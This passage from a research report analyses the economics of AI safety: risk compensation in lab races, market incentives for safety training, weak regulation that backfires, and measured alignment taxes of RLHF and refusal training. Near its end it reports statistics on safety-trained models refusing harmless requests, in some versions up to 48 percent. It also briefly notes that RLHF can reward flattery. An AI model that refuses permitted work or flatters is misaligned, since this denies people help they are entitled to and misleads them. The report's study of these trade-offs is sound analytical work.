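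His example from AI is RLHF, which makes models more reliable and so may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable, and possibly more dangerous, models. He distinguishes this from RLHF itself helping labs develop more advanced capabilities. Both could be true, but he offers the first only as a possibility and doesn't try to measure it.

An alignment windfall changes the lab's choice in two ways, both of which the same formulas can represent. One is that it raises the limit. In the table, doubling S from 20 to 40 raises the chance of survival from 47 to 69 percent. If the same work also raises the limit from 15 to 20, the chance rises only to 61 percent, and if it doubles the limit to 30, the chance stays at 47 percent. For a lab at its limit, alignment work makes the world safer only if it increases S by a larger proportion than it increases the limit.

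The other is that a windfall can give the lab more to lose. If better alignment makes the lab's existing products more profitable, and the lab would keep that income without deploying anything more powerful, k rises. Doubling S from 10 to 20 lowers the chance of survival from 61 to 47 percent if k stays at 5. If k also doubles, the lab chooses C = 10 instead of 15 and the chance of survival stays at 61 percent. If k triples to 15, the chance rises to 78 percent.

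So a profitable company may take fewer risks than one with no profits yet. This is probably the best argument that windfalls reduce risk compensation, but it depends on the income being secure. If a rival with a more powerful model would take the company's customers, holding back doesn't protect the income, and k hardly rises.

### Cheaper computing

Developers may spend a windfall on more computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a related question, which is how the price of computing affects safety. In their model, each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety:

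performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 4 is odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance.

When developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. The reason is easiest to see by doubling everything a developer spends, which multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). Let α and β both be 0.5, so that the dividing line is θ = 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling all the spending turns an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster into 77 percent, because performance outruns the safety work. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 83 percent. (The paper's introduction states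 the condition backwards, but the formal claim and the derivation agree.)

If buyers only want safe systems, θ may be low or even negative. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. Cheaper computing then makes the outcome safer. A low θ also makes close races less dangerous, because developers keep their safety high even when they are evenly matched. This supports the optimistic view of commercial pressure, as long as the safety that buyers demand also prevents disasters.

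A footnote about the same cars complicates this. A carmaker can allow self-driving only on highways, or on city streets as well. Allowing it in the city makes the car more useful but also makes a given level of safety harder to achieve. The authors expect a safety tax here even if there was none during development. The market might require cars to be safe on highways, and the company might then use every improvement to allow self-driving in more difficult places.

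The formal claims rest on numerical solutions for many sets of inputs, because the model is too complicated to solve by hand. Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, is cautious about using prices as a policy and suggests that subsidies tied to behaviour, such as a discount for developers who pass a safety audit, would probably work much better. An alignment windfall resembles such a discount if customers reward what an auditor would check.

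### How big the offset might be

Gan's calibration covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three racing labs puts 50 percent of its computing into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. They finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, both assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Setting a common research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff cuts capability research to almost nothing, lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

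If every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing on safety, the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 percent under the common rule. If the labs keep racing, it falls only from 75.0 to 53.6 percent, because they respond to the extra safety by raising capability research from 50 percent of their computing to the full 75 percent they have left. Gan's formulas imply that the risk would have been about 46 percent if they had kept research at 50 percent, so risk compensation cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. Most of the difference between 53.6 and 4.1 percent is due to how fast the labs were already racing.

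More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it yields 50 percent more knowledge, the faster race cancels 34 percent of the safety gain. If each month yields twice as much, the labs reach the maximum research share of 95 percent, and the faster race cancels 29 percent of the gain. At double the yield, the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 44 percent, but it would have fallen to 32 percent without the faster race.

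These results bear only indirectly on alignment windfalls. When the labs in Gan's model put 25 percent of their computing into safety and 75 percent into capability research, they have none left to serve customers. They shut down their products because revenue doesn't count in their final payoff. A real lab would lose its income, which should make it less willing to speed up. If alignment work made each unit of computing more valuable to customers, a lab that diverted computing from them would lose even more revenue, and the offset would probably be smaller than Gan's figures. But the extra income would also buy more computing, some of it for capability research. Gan's model can't be used to compare these effects, because computing grows at a fixed rate whatever the labs earn.

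A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), does count what customers lose. It models one lab under a regulator that limits both the lost services and the delay. Moving computing from customers to safety research, most of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, while customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff. The regulator can commit to a simple rule before it knows how well safety research works, with little loss unless safety work also advances capability. If it does, the regulator can't tell in advance how large the loss from a given rule will be. Because the lab has no rivals in this model, the results can't show whether customers who prefer aligned systems would slow a race.

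### If developers can wait for safety

In Gan's model, each lab chooses its research share once and keeps it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's model with a steadily rising safety threshold, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm earns profits throughout, which rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The firms can advance faster than the threshold rises, and once the more advanced firm is above it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

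If the danger above the threshold is low, only racing is stable, and if it is high, the only stable outcome is pacing, where the leader waits for safety or its rival to catch up. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

A safety breakthrough can push the firms toward racing or pacing, depending on which part of the model it changes. Suppose their profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, and the safety threshold rises at half their top speed. Pacing along the threshold gives them 5 percent growth and no risk. If the danger above the threshold is a constant 6 percent a year, they prefer to pace, because the danger exceeds the 5 percentage points of growth they give up. A breakthrough that makes the threshold rise at 80 percent of their top speed makes pacing more attractive, because they then give up only 2 percentage points. If a different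 breakthrough leaves the threshold's speed unchanged but halves the danger above it to 3 percent, both firms prefer to race, and they take on a 3 percent annual risk that pacing would have avoided.

This suggests that helping developers build stronger systems safely is better than making unsafe systems somewhat less dangerous. Even that may not stop a race, since Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain stable when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, provided the danger is low enough.

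Customers affect this model only through capability. A windfall that raised both firms' profits by the same percentage at every level of capability would not change their choices, because it would increase what they could lose from a disaster and what they could gain from racing by the same proportion. Income makes firms more careful only if they can earn it without being more capable, as with k in Trammell's model.

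### What would keep the offset small

Risk compensation can occur only if developers are holding something back. When Trammell published his notes in 2024, a commenter argued that AI developers weren't holding back, and that the world might continue at nearly full speed until things went very well or very badly. Safety work would then be straightforwardly good. Trammell agreed that developers were showing little restraint at the time but thought this could easily change, because they would be more cautious about systems with enormous benefits and large risks.

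There are signs of that change, at least in what developers say. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called for slowing capability development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of other American AI firms voiced support. Six companies then signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop capabilities. If developers do start holding back, cheap alignment methods will be more likely than in 2024 to make them speed up again.

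A lab responds to how safe it thinks its system is. Trammell considers a lab that believes people have done twice as much safety work as they have. With k = 0, it chooses C = 2S, and the chance of survival is 14 percent instead of 37. Alignment work could easily cause this mistake if it makes a product visibly better behaved but does little about failures the developer hasn't seen. Incidents might keep the offset small by correcting developers' beliefs. An embarrassing public failure would make the lab more careful, and losing customers over it would give the lab a direct reason to avoid another. But that only works for failures that show up in small incidents before they cause a large one. A company may also tolerate a certain number of incidents a year, in which case a safer product lets it take on more customers and riskier uses until incidents return to that number.

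Reliability may limit releases more than fear of disaster does. An AI agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a ten-step task about 90 percent of the time. If customers won't accept less than that, the company can't sell the agent for twenty-step tasks, however keen it is to beat its rivals. Suppose alignment work raises the success rate to 99.5 percent a step. The company can then sell the same ten-step tasks with half as many failures, or sell twenty-step tasks that still fail about 10 percent of the time. The second choice uses up the whole improvement and doubles the work the agent does between human checks. The improvement will mostly go toward reducing failures only if customers would rather have fewer errors than hand over longer tasks.

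## A market where business customers pay for fewer errors

The race with paying customers assumed the extra amount v that buyers would pay for a careful product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) derives the value of safety from what errors cost the businesses that use AI. A provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. In Tsoy's example, these are travel agencies that use the model as a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot cuts an agency's costs, but it occasionally gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which hurts the agency's reputation. The provider isn't legally liable for these mistakes, and its own reputation doesn't suffer.

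The order of moves is:

1. The provider chooses how much data to use for safety training.
2. The provider and each agency bargain over the access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone knows the earlier steps and can work out what will follow. Nobody races to finish first, and the only reward is ordinary profit.

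### How much safety an agency buys

Each sale costs an agency

a + b / n^β

where n is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot and b is what errors cost per sale at the baseline of n = 1. The exponent β measures how quickly errors fall as the data grow. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the cost of errors. Everything else is in a, including errors that no amount of data would prevent. The formula follows research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error rate falls with more training data.

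Tsoy assumes that extra safety data never make the chatbot less useful, because developers can mix in other data that preserve its abilities. The value of a already includes any loss of performance from safety, so more safety costs only money.

Say a unit of data costs λ, and A is the profit an agency loses when each sale costs one unit more. With k units of data in total, errors cost the agency A × b / k^β, and one more unit of data saves it βbA / k^(β+1). The agency keeps adding data until the saving only just covers the price:

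k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

An agency therefore wants more safety data when errors are expensive, when its profit is sensitive to costs, and when data are cheap. The response is less than proportional. At β = 1, k is the square root of bA/λ, so if errors become four times as expensive, the agency only doubles its safety data.

As an invented example, suppose errors would cost an agency $625,000 with the baseline model, and a unit of data costs $1,000. With β = 1, the agency wants √625 = 25 units. The remaining errors cost it $25,000, but preventing more of them would cost more than it would save.

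Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb had earlier used the same formula for the risk of a computer security breach. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) discusses their model, whose best-known result is that a firm should generally spend no more than about 37 percent of the loss it expects. With β = 1, an agency never gains from spending more than a quarter of what errors would cost it with the baseline model.

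The 25 units include whatever the provider has already done. The provider's data suit each agency's tasks less well, so n of its units count as only n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5 and the provider uses 100 units, they count as 10 and the agency buys the other 15. If the provider uses more, the agency buys less, and the total stays at 25 until the provider's data alone count as more than 25.

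### Competition that raises safety

How much business the agencies can take from each other depends on their substitutability, γ, which runs from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. If two agencies have γ = 0.5 and one starts making fewer errors, its costs fall and it sells more, while its rival's sales fall by a quarter of that increase.

Two agencies that shared their profits would count only the remaining three quarters as a gain. An agency acting alone counts the whole amount, so its A is 4/3 as large. At β = 1, it puts √(4/3) ≈ 1.155 times as much data behind its chatbot as would maximise joint profit. Taking business from a rival is a reason to add safety here, because an agency wins that business by having fewer errors, whereas in a race to finish first it was a reason to cut safety.

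Joint profit isn't a very demanding standard, since it leaves out travellers, who gain when lower costs bring lower prices. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximises "market welfare", meaning profits plus what customers gain from buying. The two agencies are about 13 percent below that level. The next table extends the comparison to more agencies, using Tsoy's formulas with the same γ and β:

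| Agencies | Safety data compared with joint-profit level | Compared with market-welfare level | Compared with two agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +15% | −13% | the same |
| 4 | +41% | −6% | −13% |
| 8 | +83% | +1% | −28% |

As competition increases, the agencies' investment in safety data reaches the market-welfare level and slightly exceeds it, but each chatbot has less safety data. With more rivals, each agency sells less and so loses less in total from errors. The agencies' investment falls, but the standards it is compared with fall faster. The claim that competition makes firms invest more in safety is therefore true only in comparison with what the same firms would invest if they coordinated.

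Market welfare also leaves out the harm that errors do to travellers, except where the agency pays for it. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds that it can raise or lower the ideal level. More safety data prevent some errors, but they also lower costs and so increase sales, which leads to more of the errors that training can't remove. If most errors are preventable, the ideal level goes up.

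### How the provider gets paid

The provider earns something from safety because it bargains with agencies over the fee. An agency that doesn't reach a deal goes without the chatbot. The gain from a deal is what the chatbot saves the agency, minus the cost of the remaining errors and of the agency's own safety data. The fee covers the cost of running the model and gives the provider a share φ of this gain, where φ is its bargaining power. When the provider does safety training that an agency would otherwise have paid for, the gain grows and the fee rises. This fee formula is exact for flat subscriptions. Fees per token, the unit in which providers meter text, raise the cost of each sale and lead the provider to invest less in safety.

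Suppose 40 agencies each want 25 units of data, data costs everyone $1,000 a unit, and ρ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5. If the provider uses n units, it saves each agency √n units and collects half of the saving, so it stops at 100 units. If it collected the whole saving, it would use 400.

The difference doesn't affect safety in this case, because the agencies make up the shortfall. If the provider supplies 100 units, each agency buys 15, and the total cost to everyone is $700,000. If it supplies 400, each agency buys 5, and the total is $600,000. The agencies would all be better off paying the provider to do more, but each bargains separately, so nobody arranges it.

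Underinvestment by the provider lowers safety only if the provider does all the safety training, which can happen when it has many customers or its data are cheap. With ten agencies and the same γ, β, ρ and φ, its effective safety data would be about 19 percent below the market-welfare level but 26 percent above the joint-profit level. The provider receives only part of each agency's gain, which reduces its incentive to invest, but that gain includes business taken from rivals, which increases its incentive even though the industry as a whole doesn't gain from it.

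The competition here is among the provider's customers, whereas race models describe competition among providers. Tsoy suggests that rival providers would lower the fees and leave investment unchanged, because a customer's option of going elsewhere affects the size of the fee but not how it varies with safety. This seems to overlook the loss of customers. A provider that loses half its customers to a rival collects half as much in fees from the same data. In the example with 40 agencies, it would use 25 units instead of 100.

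### When outsiders bear the harm

An agency responds to errors that cost it money. Harm to outsiders is an externality, so it doesn't enter b.

This report uses Tsoy's formula to calculate the size of the gap. Suppose customers bear 1% of a harm and outsiders bear 99%. Assume also that the agency takes full account of its customers' share, which is generous because buyers often can't judge how safe a product is. The agency then acts as if b were a hundredth of its true size. At β = 1, it invests √(1/100), or a tenth, of what the whole harm would justify.

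In money, suppose the total harm with the baseline model is $10 million, of which $100,000 reaches the agency, and data again cost $1,000 a unit:

| | Agency's choice | Counting the whole harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | 10 units | 100 units |
| Cost of data | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Harm that remains | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $1,010,000 | $200,000 |

The agency spends $10,000 on data and has $10,000 of error costs left, and spending more would cost it more than it saved. Outsiders suffer $990,000 of harm, most of which another $90,000 of data would have prevented. Applying Tsoy's welfare formula for consumer harm to the outsiders instead gives almost the same result for two agencies, 10.3 percent rather than 10 percent.

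Underinvestment increases the remaining harm by a larger factor when safety training works better, that is, when β is higher. At β = 0.5, errors fall slowly with data, and the agency invests less than 5 percent of the justified amount, but the remaining harm is only about five times as large as it should be. At β = 3, the agency invests 32 percent, but the remaining harm is about 32 times as large as it should be.

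Competition can't close a gap of this size. In the first table, going from two agencies to eight didn't even raise the amount of data behind each chatbot.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a similar result about checking the work of AI agents. Each company that deploys agents bears only part of the cost to society when something goes wrong, so it does too little checking. Its share falls towards zero if enforcement is weak or the harm is spread thinly and arrives late. Checking also creates tools and shared knowledge that help other companies, which gives each company a second reason to check too little.

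Some evidence from computer security suggests that companies do ignore harm to outsiders. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with executives responsible for security spending, who gave little, if any, consideration to harm outside the firm. In four case studies, including the retailer Target and the bank JPMorgan Chase, firms raised their security spending sharply after a major breach, even though such breaches usually had little long-term effect on a firm's finances. These interviews and cases predate modern AI, but the decision is much the same, and Tsoy's formula was originally for security spending.

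Making somebody liable for the harm to outsiders would put that harm back into b. Tsoy finds that if the provider and the agency bargain over the agency's safety data as well as the fee, moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider leaves safety investment and profits unchanged, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. Making companies liable for harm that nobody paid for before raises safety investment, provided that training can prevent most of that harm. If it can't, the extra cost mainly shrinks the market and can lower investment.

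*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the legal position on this point as poor. Contracts divide losses between the provider and the company that deploys its system, but they don't cover the person harmed. It also warns that any party not exposed to losses will invest too little. Tsoy's result qualifies this, since a provider with no liability still invests when its customers are liable and can bargain with it. If the customers aren't liable either, bargaining doesn't give the provider this incentive to invest.

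Tsoy states that the model covers lower-impact errors and doesn't account for catastrophic risks. The formulas also depend on this restriction, because they are approximations that hold when errors cost little compared with profits, and they treat accidents as a steady expense that grows with sales. A catastrophe might happen once and cost far more than the company is worth. Since the company can't lose more than everything it has, it could then take into account much less than one hundredth of the harm.

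Extending the model to several kinds of safety creates a related problem. Each kind has its own data and its own losses from failure. An agency chooses its spending on each separately, so it could spend heavily on preventing rude answers and nothing on preventing a failure that only hurts outsiders. This is the earlier division between paying and residual safety, with no spillover between them.

### Minimum standards that backfire

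A government could also require a minimum level of safety, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak requirement can make products less safe. The paper models a generalist, which builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. They first agree how to divide the revenue. Then the generalist raises safety from zero, at a cost equal to the square of the level it reaches, and the specialist raises it further, at a cost equal to the square of the increase. In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety.

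If they split the revenue equally, the generalist stops at 0.25, where a little more safety would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason, which brings safety to 0.50. Each earns 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current 0.50. The generalist can then do nothing, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. Reaching 0.49 costs the specialist 0.240 and earns it 0.245, so it stays in the market with almost no profit. The generalist earns 0.245 without doing any work, and safety falls to 0.49.

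With an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 would cause a larger drop, of about a quarter. In the version Laufer and colleagues work through, the two companies renegotiate the split once they know the rule. The generalist's share rises to about 88 percent, and safety still ends at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also prove that, for every fixed split that leaves both companies a share, some weak requirement lowers safety.

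Requirements on both companies can do much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles to 1 and each earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Both would prefer this outcome even without a rule, but neither could trust the other to do its part.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety requirement on the agencies never lowers safety. If it is below the level they would choose anyway, nothing changes. If it is above that level, they meet it and the provider does at least as much on safety as before. Tsoy attributes the difference to the other model's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of bargaining and competition.

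The bargaining alone seems enough to explain the difference between the two models. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to split revenue before anyone invests, so the generalist can leave work to the specialist and still collect the same share. In Tsoy's model, the provider bargains after training, over what remains once the agency has paid for its own safety data. If the provider does less, the agency has less to share and the provider's fee is lower.

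This can be checked by keeping the costs of Laufer and colleagues, with a single specialist and no competition, and changing only the bargaining. Suppose the generalist invests first, and the two then split the net gain equally through a flat fee. The specialist now keeps all the extra revenue from its own work, so it adds 0.5 to safety. The generalist still invests 0.25, which brings safety to 0.75, and earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires 0.74 and the generalist does nothing, the specialist has to spend 0.55 to earn 0.74. That leaves 0.19 to share, and the generalist gets about 0.10. It earns more by investing 0.25 as before, so the rule doesn't backfire.

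The better version probably depends on the customer. A bank that negotiates its own contract can push for a lower price if it has to do a lot of safety work itself. A small developer who pays the list price can't, and the provider may hardly notice what the developer spends on safety. A weak rule that applies only to companies building on top of a model is riskier in the second case.

In both models, strict rules can make a company leave. In the example with outsiders, requiring the full 100 units of data would raise the agency's combined bill for data and errors from $20,000 to $101,000. If the chatbot saves the agency less than that, the agency will stop using it, even if the savings would have outweighed the remaining harm.

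## Training chat models to follow instructions

In Tsoy's model, a travel agency pays for alignment work because errors cost it money. The closest real counterpart is the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. This training relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is the strongest case for a negative alignment tax, where alignment work improves a model's performance, but the best-known evidence dates from 2022. Later studies found that a related kind of training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, can greatly reduce their abilities.

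### A small model that people preferred to a large one

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3, which had only learned to predict the next word of a text. A team of 40 contractors wrote the sample answers that GPT-3 learned to imitate. They also ranked answers to train the reward model, the second model in the process Leike described.

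Raters then compared the two models on requests from customers whose data was not used in training. The largest InstructGPT has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the same as GPT-3. Raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, whether or not GPT-3 had that prompt.

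The computing needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its size, so the small InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 with under 1 percent of the computing. On Leike's measure, that is a performance tax of about −99 percent, but only for raters' preferences on this mix of requests. On a test of truthfulness, the same small model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size.

The training also took little computing. GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second). Training the model to imitate the contractors' answers took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, which together add 1.8 percent. These figures exclude experimental runs and the contractors' pay. Leike guessed that the whole development tax was 5 to 20 percent, so people and experiments probably cost more than the final training runs.

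The first version of InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) and a test of translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that it would give people a reason to use unaligned models. They reduced the losses on every benchmark by mixing more of GPT-3's original training text into InstructGPT's training, and raters liked the answers just as much. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged in reading comprehension and translation.

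The remaining loss probably mattered little to most customers. Only about 18 percent of their requests were for the question answering and classification that such benchmarks tend to measure, while about 57 percent were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

### Losses in small models and gains in large ones

Anthropic published a similar study the same year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained models of several sizes with RLHF and compared each with its raw version on seven benchmarks. RLHF made the small models much worse. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every benchmark except the TriviaQA quiz when the prompt contained no examples, and did about as well as their raw versions when it contained a few. The researchers called the losses "alignment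 taxes" and the gains "alignment bonuses".

RLHF on ordinary conversation also raised the programming scores of models that Anthropic had already trained on code. Bai and colleagues suggest that large models benefit from RLHF partly because they forget less when they learn something new. They warn that people who study alignment only in small models could reach the wrong conclusions about large ones.

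Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found a clear tax in a model with 3 billion parameters. They first taught it to follow instructions, then ran RLHF with Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness and tested it along the way. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Their baseline was the model that already followed instructions, so the tax they measured leaves out anything the model gained from that earlier step.

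The best remedy Lin and colleagues found was simply to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF, which gave a better trade-off between reward and lost ability than nearly all the alternatives. A refined version, which averages different layers in different proportions, raised the chat model Zephyr-7B-β's win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1 to 9.3 percent and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. Ordinary training had apparently sacrificed some ability unnecessarily. Lin and colleagues say that their method reduces the loss of ability but does not eliminate it.

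### Where the gain comes from

A raw model often has an ability that a user can't easily get at. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, presumably because a page with one assignment on it often has others. InstructGPT wrote the story. In another example, the researchers asked what a list in a piece of code was for, and GPT-3 gave four multiple-choice options. It answered that question properly about half the time, so it had the knowledge but used it unreliably. (The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the difference.)

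When a user asks for a story in French about a frog, a pretrained model may continue with a list of other assignments instead of writing the story. RLHF makes the useful continuation more likely. Raters prefer the story to the list, the reward model learns to score stories higher, and reinforcement learning trains the model to write them more often. The model already knows French and what a frog is from pretraining.

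Prompts with worked examples provide some of the same benefit as instruction training, because they show a raw model what kind of text should come next. When the raw model was given such a prompt, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85 to 71 percent. In Anthropic's study, prompts of this kind removed the benchmark advantage that training gave large models. Much of the alignment bonus therefore seems to come from making it easier to use what the model already knew.

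A developer can gain the added product value from instruction training only once per model. Leading developers all use RLHF or something like it, so nobody competes against raw models anymore. The 2022 comparisons with raw models therefore can't be used to estimate what additional alignment work would earn. The training also rewards whatever raters like, including flattery, and a model that behaves well in chat may still misbehave when it works as an agent.

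### Following instructions and refusing them

People use the word "alignment" both for helping users and for declining to help them. InstructGPT is good at helping users. When researchers told it to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared. When they asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did, because it was also better at following bad instructions.

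Anthropic's researchers collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, workers chose the more helpful of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer, which the training then discouraged. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both together worked, and larger reward models handled the mixture better. Chat models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained for both.

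In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers started from a purely helpful model and then trained it to be harmless as well. A developer can therefore stop at a model that is raw, helpful, or both helpful and harmless. The alignment bonus of Bai and colleagues is the difference between a helpful and harmless model and a raw one. A developer who only wants to win would compare the helpful and harmless model with the merely helpful one, and the bonus doesn't measure that difference. The same problem arises in the race with two kinds of safety, where the part that made the product more valuable had no effect on how much of the residual part the leader chose.

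Training a chat model only to be helpful can make it less safe. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a benchmark of harmful requests. The model complied with 7.5 percent of the requests at first, 57 percent after further training on helpfulness preferences, and 5.7 percent after training on safety preferences.

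Helpfulness benefits the person who pays for the model, while refusals mostly protect other people, such as the targets of scams. Refusals also have some commercial value, because they can save the developer from embarrassment and some businesses want a chatbot that won't produce offensive text. But refusal is still much closer to residual safety than following instructions is.

### What refusal training costs

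Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the cost for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They took s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by teaching an ordinary chat model to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions. They did this with two datasets. The answers in DirectRefusal consist of a short, fixed passage of thought and an immediate refusal, while those in SafeChain reason at length. The researchers then tested the model on three benchmarks of maths and science and on 1,000 new harmful questions:

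| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal training | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain training | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at these problems than it had been before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points and halved the harmful answers. Results varied by model. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model lost only 1 point on a science benchmark after SafeChain training, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 51 to 42 percent. A third model lost 8 points and became no safer.

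The design probably exaggerates the loss of ability a company would see. The training set held only harmful questions, with no ordinary problems to help the model keep its other skills. The DirectRefusal data also included a thousand examples with almost no reasoning, which may have taught the model to reason less about everything. Some of the smaller differences are noisy. One of the three benchmarks, the AIME maths exam, has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's drop there from 40 to 30 percent is a difference of three problems. The 31-point fall in the average is too large to be explained by noise.

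The second row of the table matters as much as the losses. Learning to reason made the model a much better product, but it also weakened the effect of earlier safety training and more than tripled the model's harmful answers.

### Methods that reduce the loss

Huang and colleagues let refusal training change every weight in the model. A common alternative, LoRA, allows only changes that can be written as the product of two much smaller matrices, which limits how many directions the training can move in. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that this gave about the same safety as changing every weight and kept reasoning scores close to the original. Even a single direction per matrix was enough. Refusing harmful requests seems to be simple to add to a model, while reasoning uses much more of it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement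 in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other approaches, including one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning.

Niu and colleagues look for ways to change a model's weights during safety training without affecting ordinary tasks. They run ordinary tasks through the model and record the inputs to each layer, which the layer multiplies by its weights. For example, a tiny layer with weights (2, 3) turns the input (1, 0) into 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2. If ordinary tasks only produce inputs whose second number is 0, safety training can change the 3 without affecting them, and the change still alters the layer's output for an input like (1, 1) from a harmful request. The method removes the part of each safety update that would change the output on ordinary inputs.

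Real tasks rarely leave a direction completely unused, so Niu and colleagues also treat a direction as free if ordinary tasks hardly use it. They report almost no loss on seven tests of general ability. The method presumably protects only the abilities that the recorded tasks exercise.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on safety and reasoning at the same time and compares the two updates at every step. If the safety update would make reasoning worse, the method removes the conflicting part. For example, if reasoning improves in the direction (0, 1) and the safety update is (1, −1), the method uses (1, 0) instead.

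With this method, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek raised its average score on safety tests from 44 to 93, while its average on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge slipped from 65.5 to 64.8. A 14-billion-parameter model's average on the same five tests rose from 73.4 to 73.8. Some individual scores changed more than the averages. For example, the smaller model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on one coding test. Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as zero whenever ability improves, so their measure can't be negative.

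Tests of ability miss another cost, which is that a model may refuse harmless requests. Sun and colleagues measured this for the 7-billion model with prompts that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process would be:

| Safety training | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 5% |
| SafeChain | 59% | 2% |
| STAR-1 (another dataset) | 94% | 35% |
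| SAVeR² | 99% | 48% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples added | 96% | 22% |

Adding harmless examples to the training halved the false refusals and slightly reduced safety, but false refusals remained more than four times as common as in the untrained model. Matching safety scores suggest that the ability results for this model come from the version that refused 48 percent, so the version customers would prefer may have done better or worse on maths and coding.

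How much the better version's extra refusals hurt a developer's business depends on who its customers are. If one request in a hundred looks dangerous but isn't, the extra refusals affect about one request in 570, which most people would never notice. For security researchers, half of whose requests might look dangerous but be harmless, they would affect 9 percent, a strong reason to switch to a less careful supplier.

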